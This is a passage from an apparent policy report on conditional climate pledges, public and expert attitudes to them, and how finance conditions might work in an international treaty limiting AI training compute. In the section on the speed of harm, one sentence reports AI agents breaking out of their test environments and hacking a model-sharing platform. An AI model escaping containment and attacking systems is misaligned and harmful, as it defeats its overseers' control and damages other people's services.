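The first experiment used a vignette, a short description of a situation in which researchers vary some details at random. Respondents read that countries would need to cut emissions by an average of 30 per cent by 2030 to keep the planet safe for humans, then chose the cut their own country should promise. Later in the survey, they read about a hypothetical pledge by another country and answered the same question again.

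The researchers set the foreign pledge relative to each person's first answer. The table shows the five versions for somebody who first chose 40 per cent, and how each changed the average second answer compared with a foreign pledge equal to the first answer.

| Foreign country's pledge | Effect on the cut people wanted at home |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent | Smaller cut |
| 30 per cent, plus 10 if other countries agree to the same | Smaller cut |
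| 40 per cent | The point of comparison |
| 40 per cent, plus 10 if other countries agree to the same | No increase |
| 50 per cent | Slightly larger cut |

People discounted the conditional part of a pledge. A foreign country that offered a 30 per cent cut plus a conditional 10 could end up cutting as much as one that promised 40 outright, but its offer led people to want smaller cuts at home. People wanted slightly larger cuts at home only when an unconditional pledge exceeded the cut they had first named.

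The researchers expected people to respond more to a country they saw as similar to their own, but found no consistent pattern. They had to drop the German responses because a coding error kept Germans from seeing all five versions.

The pledges in this experiment were conditional on other countries also cutting their emissions, not on finance. The result therefore concerns conditional pledges in general and provides little direct evidence about finance conditions.

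### Which countries people would fund

The second experiment did test a finance condition. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two packages whose features vary at random. If people choose packages with a certain feature more often, the random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to that feature.

In this experiment, people chose which of two hypothetical developing countries should have priority for financial and technical assistance. Each country promised to cut emissions by 0 to 50 per cent whether or not it got help, and some promised another 10 per cent if they got help. The countries also differed in income and in who would monitor the agreement. Each person made three choices.

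To isolate the effect of the condition, the researchers compared pledges with the same total, such as an unconditional 30 per cent and an unconditional 20 per cent plus a conditional 10. People generally gave priority to countries with larger pledges. But making the last 10 percentage points conditional reduced a country's chance of being chosen, unless the unconditional part was already large. The pattern was similar in the sample's prominent donor countries.

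Respondents tended to favour countries that would cut emissions regardless of assistance over countries that would cut only if they received it. This is a strange preference if the aim is to cut emissions. Suppose two countries of equal size want the same assistance, and a donor can help only one. The first will cut emissions by 10 per cent regardless, and the second will cut by 10 per cent only if it gets help. A donor who believed both pledges should help the second country, because both countries would then make cuts, whereas helping the first would leave the second doing nothing.

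Perhaps they didn't believe the second country would act even with help. They may also have wanted to reward a government that was already doing something, or seen assistance as support for good policy rather than a way to buy extra cuts. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges with little unconditional ambition reduce people's willingness to transfer resources. This goes slightly beyond what their question measured. Respondents had to choose between two countries, so their answers show which one they would prioritize but not whether they would give less in total. The assistance also came from "the global community", so respondents didn't have to consider their own taxes.

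Many real pledges resemble the ones people liked least. In the researchers' list of national plans, the Gambia offered to cut emissions 49.7 per cent below its forecast, with 2.6 points unconditional, and the Philippines offered 72.29 per cent, with 2.71 points unconditional. But the experiment tested conditional parts of no more than 10 points. Voters in donor countries might be more tolerant of a small unconditional pledge if their money could secure another 47 points, as it could in the Gambia.

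### What people want from their own government

In the third experiment, also a conjoint, people chose between two pledges that their own country could make. The unconditional part again ranged from 0 to 50 per cent, and some pledges added 10 per cent if other countries agreed to do the same.

For smaller pledges, people preferred no condition. For the largest, making the last 10 percentage points of the cut conditional raised support by around 5 percentage points. For example, if 50 out of 100 people would have chosen a flat cut of 50 per cent, about 55 would have chosen a cut of 40 per cent plus a conditional 10 points.

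The preference changed at about 30 per cent, though the paper is inconsistent about what happened at exactly that level. Respondents had just read that 30 per cent was necessary to keep the planet safe. They may have a real sense of their country's fair share, beyond which they want others to help, or they may have treated the number in the survey's introduction as the right answer. If they did the latter, a survey that mentioned 45 per cent could have moved the change to 45.

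People in Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico had much the same preferences, although their governments had all made conditional pledges. This is some evidence against the idea that governments set conditions because their voters want an excuse to do nothing. Voters who wanted an excuse should have preferred a condition on the first 10 per cent as well as the last. But respondents could support a large cut without having to pay more for electricity, which weakens this evidence.

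Aklin and colleagues infer that conditional pledges appeal mainly to audiences at home. But Fransen and Meckling (2026), in *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges*, interviewed 40 policymakers and experts and found that governments aim their pledges mainly at international actors. Attracting climate finance was one of six objectives, pursued by the countries eligible for it. A government could well be aiming its pledge at foreign officials and development banks, whose reactions a survey of the public doesn't measure.

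### Whether people act on reciprocity

Many models of climate cooperation assume that a country will do less if others do less. Public opinion surveys only partly support this. Tingley and Tomz (2013) surveyed people in 26 countries for *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*. According to Aklin and colleagues, respondents wanted more action at home when other countries did more, but there was little sign that they wanted less when others fell short. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022), in *Domestic provision of global public goods*, found that other countries' behaviour affected opinion in China and the United States only in some circumstances. In other experiments, in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, people did want reciprocity, apparently because they cared about fairness.

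If voters in a recipient country want action whatever other countries do, donors have some reason to doubt the recipient government's threat not to act without money. But voters who won't punish foreign governments for doing too little may still refuse to pay for a measure that their own government can't afford.

### Support for transfers in the United States and India

Voters who dislike conditional pledges might still be willing to send money abroad. In *Climate Action from Abroad*, Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2025) used conjoint experiments to study what makes climate transfers popular. They surveyed 2,006 Americans in 2022 and 1,459 Indians in 2022 and 2023, and each person compared four pairs of transfer programmes.

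Americans were sensitive to cost. Support fell by about eight percentage points for each additional 1 per cent of a taxpayer's monthly budget that a programme would take. They also preferred spending at home to spending in a developing country. Two features raised support:

| Feature of the programme | Change in Americans' support |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent of rich countries have similar programmes, instead of 10 per cent | Up 5 points |
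| 90 per cent of rich countries have similar programmes, instead of 10 per cent | Up 11 points |
| 15 per cent of the money compensates people harmed by climate change or climate policy, instead of none | Up about 10 points |

The first two rows suggest that voters in donor countries care whether other donors pay. If voters want their government to pay when others do, each donor would be less tempted to leave the others to pay, as donors were in the earlier example with four donors. One donor's withdrawal would also spread more easily, though the survey had no question about withdrawals.

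In India, Gaikwad and colleagues tested conditions that donors might impose on the recipient. A requirement to improve gender equality made a programme more popular, but requirements to strengthen the rights of religious minorities or to increase trade had no detectable effect. Since no condition clearly reduced support, these estimates are little evidence for their conclusion that Indians generally prefer fewer conditions.

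Indian respondents also preferred programmes with monitoring to those without it, and they most preferred joint monitoring by the Indian and donor governments. Their government has opposed conditions on climate finance. If the public accepts monitoring more readily than its negotiators do, performance conditions may be easier to win support for in recipient countries than one would expect from the negotiations. However, the sample was richer and better educated than India as a whole, and none of the conditions required India to close a coal plant or cut its emissions by a set amount.

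Other surveys have found more enthusiasm for sharing money across borders. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Encouraging findings on public acceptance of global climate policy* (2025) reports strong support worldwide for a global carbon price whose revenue would go back to people in equal shares, which would redistribute money to poorer countries. Respondents may see this as a system with the same rules for everyone, whereas to evaluate a conditional pledge, they have to judge one foreign government's promise.

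### What climate experts believe about pledges

Negotiators and scientists know much more than the public about which governments keep their pledges. In a study published in 2022, David Victor, who had earlier studied the ozone treaty's non-compliance procedure, surveyed more than 800 of them with Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg. They drew their sample from people who had registered for the annual climate conferences, according to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*. The experts rated each pledge's credibility and its ambition relative to the country's economic strength.

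The experts thought the most ambitious pledges were also the most credible. They rated Europe highest for both ambition and credibility, and put the United States and Brazil last for credibility. Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate*, the researchers' own summary, reports that stable politics and good institutions explained credibility better than a country's economic position or its exposure to climate damage.

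Experts from outside the OECD were optimistic about their own countries' pledges, even though many of those pledges depended on finance that might not come. The researchers think this is because governments had begun to see climate policy as a way to promote growth and reduce air pollution. If so, many would act even if their conditions were not met.

Teng Fei, a climate policy researcher at Tsinghua University, interprets the same results differently. In *Ambitious and credible pledges*, Teng points out that the survey covered promises to cut emissions but paid little attention to promises of finance. Experts expected high compliance from low-income countries, and Teng takes this as a sign that the experts also expected the money to arrive. If so, their confidence in the pledges should have fallen when donors cut their budgets.

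Repeating the survey could help to decide between the two explanations. The researchers completed the original in 2020, according to Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, before donors had missed the $100 billion goal and five years before the United States stopped its climate finance. If experts are still as confident in poor countries' pledges, Teng's explanation would look weaker.

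Aklin and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that a conditional pledge can signal a lack of commitment. The evidence is indirect because the experts rated each country's pledge as a whole. A country with weak institutions might also both attach conditions and fail to deliver, without the conditions causing the failure.

### Laboratory games

Survey respondents lose nothing if they misjudge a pledge, but in laboratory games players' earnings depend on what they and the others do. Most of these games are public good games, in which each player can keep some money or put it into a common project that benefits everybody. In the usual version, players cannot make a binding offer to contribute only if others do.

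*Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* reports a game with one leader and three followers. Unlike in the vignette experiment, a conditional promise could raise contributions in this game if it was credible and keeping it made a substantial difference to the followers. But neither credibility nor the size of that difference had a significant effect if the leader gained disproportionately. That could be a problem for climate finance, where the party making the offer may well have the most to gain, as in the earlier worked example, where donors gained six times as much as the recipient.

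Other games have resembled the Paris Agreement more closely. In one, groups of five players, each with €15.50, chose a common target, announced individual pledges and then decided what to contribute. Some groups also reviewed one another's pledges. The reviews were more likely to change targets and pledges than contributions, and any increase in contributions was fairly small.

In one experiment, pledges increased cooperation more when they took effect only if everyone approved them. This let people who were willing to cooperate if others did make an offer without risking being the only one to contribute. In another experiment, groups that negotiated a single commitment for all members cooperated more than groups whose members each set their own, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. The single commitment worked best when somebody enforced it.

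*A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* put players in groups of six "countries" that had to agree on how much of their emissions, and therefore their wealth, each could keep. In the first two rounds, their demands could add up to no more than 60 per cent of the group's wealth. The limit fell by 10 points every two rounds, to 30 per cent in rounds seven and eight. If they still had no agreement, each player kept only 10 per cent, so even the last available deal was worth three times as much to the group as failure.

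Some players could also make side deals with similar countries to limit their own demands. These deals led large emitters to ask for less but did not guarantee that the whole group would agree. Since no player paid another to cut emissions, the game only loosely resembles a finance condition.

Economists have tested payments in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Players cooperated much more often when they could first make binding offers to pay each other for cooperating. This is encouraging for treaties that pay countries to act, but the experimenter enforced the offers, whereas donors to a climate fund can promise money and then not send it.

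### How the results compare with the models

Heitzig and colleagues make the most optimistic prediction about conditional promises. In their mechanism, each government submits a binding schedule showing how much it will do for each level of action by the others. The actions can be of different kinds, so a recipient could promise half of its planned restraint for $4 billion and all of it for $8 billion, while donors promised the matching payments. The largest deal consistent with both schedules would be full restraint for $8 billion.

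An outcome is in the "core" if no group of countries could make all its members better off by acting on its own. Heitzig and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about preferences, the outcomes in the core are exactly those that remain stable when any group of countries can change its schedules together. Countries that talk beforehand should therefore be able to agree on an efficient outcome immediately, and those that can't talk should still reach one if they repeat the game and adjust their schedules by a simple rule.

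The laboratory results are broadly consistent with the model, because conditional promises did best when players had reason to believe them. The survey results don't refute it either. Aklin and colleagues described pledges like those under the Paris Agreement, which nobody enforces, so respondents may have been right to discount them. To test the model, a survey would have to compare an ordinary conditional pledge with one that a country could not break.

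The experiment on assistance is harder to reconcile with the models. In the models, donors pay for restraint that they would not otherwise get, so they have no reason to pay a country that will act anyway. But respondents were more inclined to help such a country. If governments follow their voters on this, a developing country has to show commitment to get money, yet donors no longer need to pay for any cut it promises unconditionally. A plan that combines substantial unconditional cuts with additional conditional ones is a reasonable response to both pressures, and it had the most support in the experiment.

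### From survey answers to treaties

Voters rarely see the conditions in a foreign country's climate plan. Officials and development banks decide most transfers, and they can ask for project documents and past results before believing a promise. Their judgements may differ from the public's. IÉSEG's *Climate pledges* describes a study in which citizens, policymakers and scientists in the EU had different expectations of climate pledges. Public opinion probably matters more for the total aid budget than for the choice of recipients.

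The experiments also leave out the dispute that causes most of the trouble under Article 4.7, which is over whether support has been provided. Respondents read that a country would cut emissions further "if financial and technical assistance is provided", but were not told how much assistance was required or who would decide whether it had been provided. In the laboratory, the experimenter kept the accounts, so the players could not argue about whether a payment had arrived.

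A standing excuse needs that kind of argument. To study it, researchers could give a recipient player private information about its costs, let it claim that the payment was too small, and see how often it did so when the claim was false. They could then add a referee who could examine the costs, much as the Multilateral Fund's governing body does, and measure how much false claims fell and whether donors paid more as a result.

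## Arguing by analogy: finance conditions in agreements on AI

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so no government has yet claimed that donors gave it too little money to comply with one. Researchers have proposed such limits, and some would offer benefits to the countries that accept them. The ozone and climate treaties show what can happen when such benefits fall short. But a limit on training AI differs from one on CFCs, so a finance condition would have different effects.

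### What researchers have proposed

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things that leading AI countries could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and expertise; access to finished systems, for example at lower prices; and part of the profits or tax revenue. The report suggests giving these benefits only to countries that join safety agreements, which is a performance condition.

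*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines redistribution and technology transfer with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues) proposes a general treaty on AI's benefits and risks, with a separate protocol on safety. This separation could matter legally because a provision like Article 4.7 in the general treaty might not excuse a country from the protocol's limits.

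*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft of a limit on AI training. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The draft would ban training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations and have inspectors monitor training above 10^22. Members could still buy, make and use AI chips under supervision, but non-members could not get them.

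None of these proposals seems to release a country from its limits if the benefits don't arrive. Dennis and colleagues do warn that leading AI countries may break their promises, which could leave a country that had planned on the help more vulnerable than before. They think benefit-sharing schemes will probably need some way to hold donors to account.

### Where the UN talks stand

Nobody owes developing countries money for AI yet. In 2024 governments asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for "innovative voluntary financing options" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). The resulting report discussed how every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" (Digital Watch, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*). In February 2026 Guterres called for a $3 billion fund (UN News, *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure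 AI benefits all*, 2026), and in July he promised that recommendations for the fund would come soon (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

A summit on AI safety in Barbados that November also appealed to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Because the appeal was addressed to everyone, no particular donor would be in default if the money did not come.

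Guterres also asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. He leaves office at the end of December, and governments had not yet chosen a successor, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The United States is wary of the idea. In September its representative told the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports.

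At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. That would be a lot of computing for countries that have almost none, but one of the largest new data centres has several times as much.

### Three kinds of recipient

A country can only sell restraint that somebody else wants, and countries differ greatly in what they could offer.

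| Type of country | Restraint it could offer | What it would give up | What could happen if it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier developers | Allow inspections, stop chip smuggling, refuse to host secret projects | Little now, perhaps an AI industry later | A developer from elsewhere could move in |
| Hosts many chips or data centres | Register chips, turn away customers who want to exceed the limit | Rental income and investment | A prohibited run could start within days |
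| Could build frontier models | Train nothing above the limit | Commercial and military advantage | Its rivals would probably resume too |

Countries without frontier developers resemble the small states that imported all their CFCs. They lose little by showing restraint, and each could do little harm alone. They also have the best claim to assistance.

The hosts are more like the countries with CFC factories, but many are rich and may care more about a reliable supply of chips than about aid.

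Money is unlikely to persuade a country that could build frontier models to hold back. Dennis and colleagues put the United States and China in this group in January 2025, and thought that France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates could join it. China and the Emirates both count as developing countries under the UNFCCC, so copying its categories would make obligations depend on finance for two of the countries whose restraint matters most. They would probably want matching restraint from their rivals instead of money.

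The ozone treaty's threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person wouldn't work for AI either. The danger from a training run depends on the total computing power available for it, so a populous country could have very few chips per person and still train a dangerous model.

A lower limit also means that more countries need to take part. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would reach 10^24 operations in about a month, so dozens of countries could plausibly break a limit set at that level. The same chips would need 79 years to reach 10^27. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a little over six years from now, a model that currently takes 10^27 operations would take 10^24.

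### Calculating the cost and measuring delivery

Some costs of an AI limit are as easy to calculate as the cost of converting a CFC factory. A host country could show how much it spent on inspectors and monitoring equipment, and how much rent it lost by turning customers away.

The larger cost is what a country might have earned from models it never trained. Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth, so a government could choose the estimate that suited it. In the earlier payoff example, the deal held only if recipients claimed no more than two and a half times their true costs. A claim based on lost future growth could easily be ten times too high or too low.

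A treaty could avoid this by paying only for documented costs. Recipients would then have an uncompensated loss, but it may be small if they can buy good AI from abroad. Clare, Manning and Dennis note in their summary of the benefit-sharing report that people in over 150 countries have downloaded open models and that prices for advanced models are falling fast. Donors might then argue that they had delivered the benefits through the market, much as they count private investment towards their climate finance goals.

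Delivery of money or chips is easy to measure, and inspectors would have to track the chips anyway. It is harder to measure whether the recipient benefited. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* cites a UN scientific panel's finding that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. A donor could therefore provide all the computing time it promised and still leave a country with a system that few of its people could use. If the treaty required "effective" support, as the ozone and climate clauses do, the country could argue that the donor had not met its obligation, and counting chips would not settle the dispute.

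Giving countries chips creates a problem that the ozone treaty never had, because the Fund did not give countries the CFCs that the treaty controlled. A pool of 96,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a country that joins, builds up its own chip industry and then leaves. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology could intensify a race by bringing a lagging country close enough to compete. Cloud access is safer because a donor can cut it off, but for the same reason a recipient might not want to depend on it.

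### How fast the harm comes and whether anyone can undo it

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) contrasts the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone with the fast, exponential growth of AI. This difference matters a great deal for a clause that suspends a limit while governments argue about money.

The hypothetical country that exceeded its CFC limit by 200 tonnes would have added roughly a five-thousandth of peak annual world production, so an eight-month delay in dealing with the case would hardly have mattered to the ozone layer. But eight months could be long enough for a country to plan an AI training run, finish it and send the model abroad.

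The ozone treaty also deals with lasting harm, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. But the damage is roughly proportional to the amount released, and other countries could have offset the 200 tonnes by cutting slightly more. Training fewer models elsewhere cannot offset a dangerous model. Its owner could promise to delete it, but inspectors could not be sure that no copies remained.

Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before anyone trains such a model, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well, which requires more invasive monitoring. In July 2026, for example, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The agents were already trained, so a limit on training could not have stopped them.

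Most breaches would probably be harmless. The limit of 10^24 is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and developers have already released models above it. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. A country that trained a similar model during a payment dispute would add little to the danger. But a clause that lifts the limit altogether would also allow the rare run that goes far beyond what already exists, which is the main worry.

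### Denying chips to outsiders

An AI treaty that included the home countries of the main companies in the chip supply chain could threaten outsiders with a much more serious loss than the ozone treaty's trade measures did. Any country with a modest chemical industry could make CFCs, but very few can make advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them.

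The threat has limits. China is developing its own chip supply chain, and a country would keep the chips it already has, which typically last a few years. Outsiders could also download open models or rent computing abroad unless the members prevented it.

A badly drafted finance condition would create another loophole. If an AI treaty automatically restricted trade only with non-members, as the ozone treaty does, a country could suspend its limit over a payment dispute, remain a member and keep importing chips, leaving it better off than a country that openly left.

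| Feature | Ozone treaty | Climate treaties | AI compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone calculate the cost? | Yes, project by project | For projects, but not in total | For monitoring and lost rent, but not for lost growth |
| Can anyone measure delivery? | Mostly | Governments disagree on what counts | Yes for money and chips, less so for benefits |
| How quickly does a suspended limit do harm? | Over years | Over years | Possibly within months |
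| Can others make up for a breach? | Largely | Largely | Probably not, if the model is dangerous |
| Can members deny trade to outsiders? | Yes | The treaties don't provide for it | Yes, while few countries can make the chips |

### Three drafts of one clause

A hypothetical treaty sets a limit of 10^24 operations. One member hosts a data centre with 20,000 H100s, and donors have promised that member $500 million a year for accepting the limit and the inspectors. Negotiators are considering three versions of a clause on what happens if the money falls short.

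The first is an open condition in the style of Article 4.7:

> The extent to which supported Parties observe the training limit will depend on the effective delivery of support by contributing Parties.

The second adapts the notice procedure in Article 5(6) of the ozone treaty:

> A supported Party that has taken all practicable steps but cannot meet its obligations because support was inadequate may notify the Secretariat. The Parties shall decide on a response at their next annual Meeting. Until then, nobody may bring non-compliance proceedings against it.

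The third fixes the recipient's duty and penalises the donors:

> All Parties shall observe the training limit whether or not they receive support. Contributing Parties shall keep one year's contributions on deposit, from which the Secretariat shall cover any shortfall. A Party in arrears shall owe the missing sum plus 25 per cent and shall have no vote until it pays.

### What a 40 per cent shortfall would do

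Now suppose that only $300 million arrives.

Under the open condition, the country could say it owes 60 per cent of the restraint. It might obey the limit for 60 per cent of the year, or apply it to 60 per cent of its chips. Either way, it would have enough unrestricted computing for a run of about 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit. Nobody would be responsible for deciding whether this reading was correct.

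A less dangerous reading would divide the limit by the share of the money paid. With 60 per cent of the money, the country could train models with up to about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. This concession is small, equal to less than six months of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. But the limit would rise without end as payments approached zero, so drafters would need to add a ceiling, such as twice the normal limit.

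Under the notice procedure, the country files on 1 March and the Parties meet in November. It has a good case for lacking any monitoring equipment it could not afford, but a poor one for exceeding the training limit, because not training a model costs nothing up front. A factory owner needs money to stop using CFCs, while a data centre operator can comply with a training limit by not running the job. If the country is honest, its notice would therefore cover the inspections but not the limit.

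But the protection starts before anyone has judged the notice. The country could use all its chips and finish the 10^26 run by late July, more than three months before the Meeting. It would have broken the treaty, but nobody could have brought proceedings in time.

Negotiators could speed this up. Under the dispute procedure that Scher and colleagues propose, a country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Their draft also requires chips to be off whenever inspectors cannot verify how they are used. If this rule applied to a notice, it would prevent the prohibited run, but the donors' failure would cost the recipient about $29 million a month, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

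That loss would discourage false claims, because a country would hesitate to switch off a profitable data centre to support one. It would also discourage honest claims, unless donors had to compensate the country for the lost rent when the Parties upheld its notice.

Under the third version, the Secretariat takes the missing $200 million from the deposit, and the country is paid in full without changing what it does. If donors kept falling short by the same amount and never topped up the deposit, the money would last two and a half years. After that, the country would have to comply without full payment or leave.

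The hard part is penalising a powerful donor, as the dispute over whether ozone contributions were compulsory suggests. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make the United States and China the first members of the council that runs the agreement. A penalty that needed their approval would probably fail, so it would have to apply automatically.

| Version | Does the limit still apply? | Who decides? | Main weakness |
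|---|---|---|---|
| Open condition | Perhaps only in part | Nobody | The recipient can choose a dangerous reading |
| Notice procedure | Yes, but proceedings are on hold | All the Parties, months later | A run could finish before they meet |
| Fixed duty | Yes | Nobody needs to, while the deposit lasts | Powerful donors may refuse to refill it |

### The case for a finance condition

Countries that accept a limit would have good reason to doubt that the benefits will follow. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes the mixed record of earlier promises. For instance, poorer countries have provided genetic material for medical research and usually haven't received the resulting products. A right to stop complying would give countries that accept a limit more protection than a promise. A large deposit would protect them better still, because they would get money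 rather than just permission to take a risk.

The second argument concerns fairness. Countries that had no part in building frontier AI would be accepting limits to protect everyone from a danger that others created, and those limits could also preserve the lead of the countries that developed AI first. This is a strong argument for paying them, but a weaker one for lifting the limits when donors fail to pay, because a dangerous model would also threaten poor countries that had done nothing wrong. A defender of the finance condition could answer that poor countries need some way to enforce donors' promises, since they have spent decades in the climate talks asking for money they believe they are owed.

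A finance condition could also give recipients leverage, as it did in the payoff example. That might work for a country with a large data centre, but it would do little for one with no chips, since donors would hardly be affected if its duties lapsed. Such countries may do better by bargaining with something else. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its importance as a market for companies such as OpenAI and Google.

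A recipient's leverage also depends on what its government believes about AI. If the government thinks an unrestricted training run could be catastrophic, it gains from keeping the limit even when nobody pays, so donors can ignore its threat to stop complying. If it thinks the danger is exaggerated, the threat is believable, and donors who take the danger more seriously have good reason to be afraid.

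### The case against

A finance condition could give a country a lawful way out of an AI agreement when the agreement is needed most. Donors are most likely to stop paying when a new government rejects the agreement or relations between the major powers break down, and countries would also be most tempted to race to develop AI at those times. Late payments under the ozone treaty were unrelated to how much CFC a country wanted to use, but under an AI treaty a single crisis could both stop the money and make a prohibited training run more attractive.

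Donors might even default on purpose. No donor to the ozone fund wanted developing countries to use more CFCs. But a country with frontier developers could underpay an ally, wait for the ally's limit to lapse and let its own companies train models there over the cloud. Both countries could say they had followed the treaty. To prevent this, the limit would have to keep applying to foreign customers, and probably to anyone from a country in arrears.

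Supporters can reply that countries will be able to withdraw lawfully anyway. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties and found that they generally allow countries to withdraw. For a compute limit, Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If an unpaid country is going to stop complying, it may be better that it stays in the treaty, where inspectors can still see its chips.

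This reply works only if a country loses about as much by suspending the limit as by leaving. A country that withdraws gives four months' warning and loses its supply of new chips. Under the open condition, it could suspend the limit with no warning and still receive new chips. A safer clause would halt chip deliveries and keep inspectors in place during any suspension, and would cap how far the limit could rise.

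Negotiators could also attach the finance condition to future obligations instead of the existing limit, much as developing countries asked for money before agreeing to faster ozone phase-outs. Finke's proposed agreement would end after five years unless its members extended it or agreed on conditions for relaxing the limit. Recipients could refuse to renew it until donors had paid their arrears, and everyone would know the renewal date in advance. But AI can change a lot in five years, and donors would feel the least pressure to pay just after each renewal.
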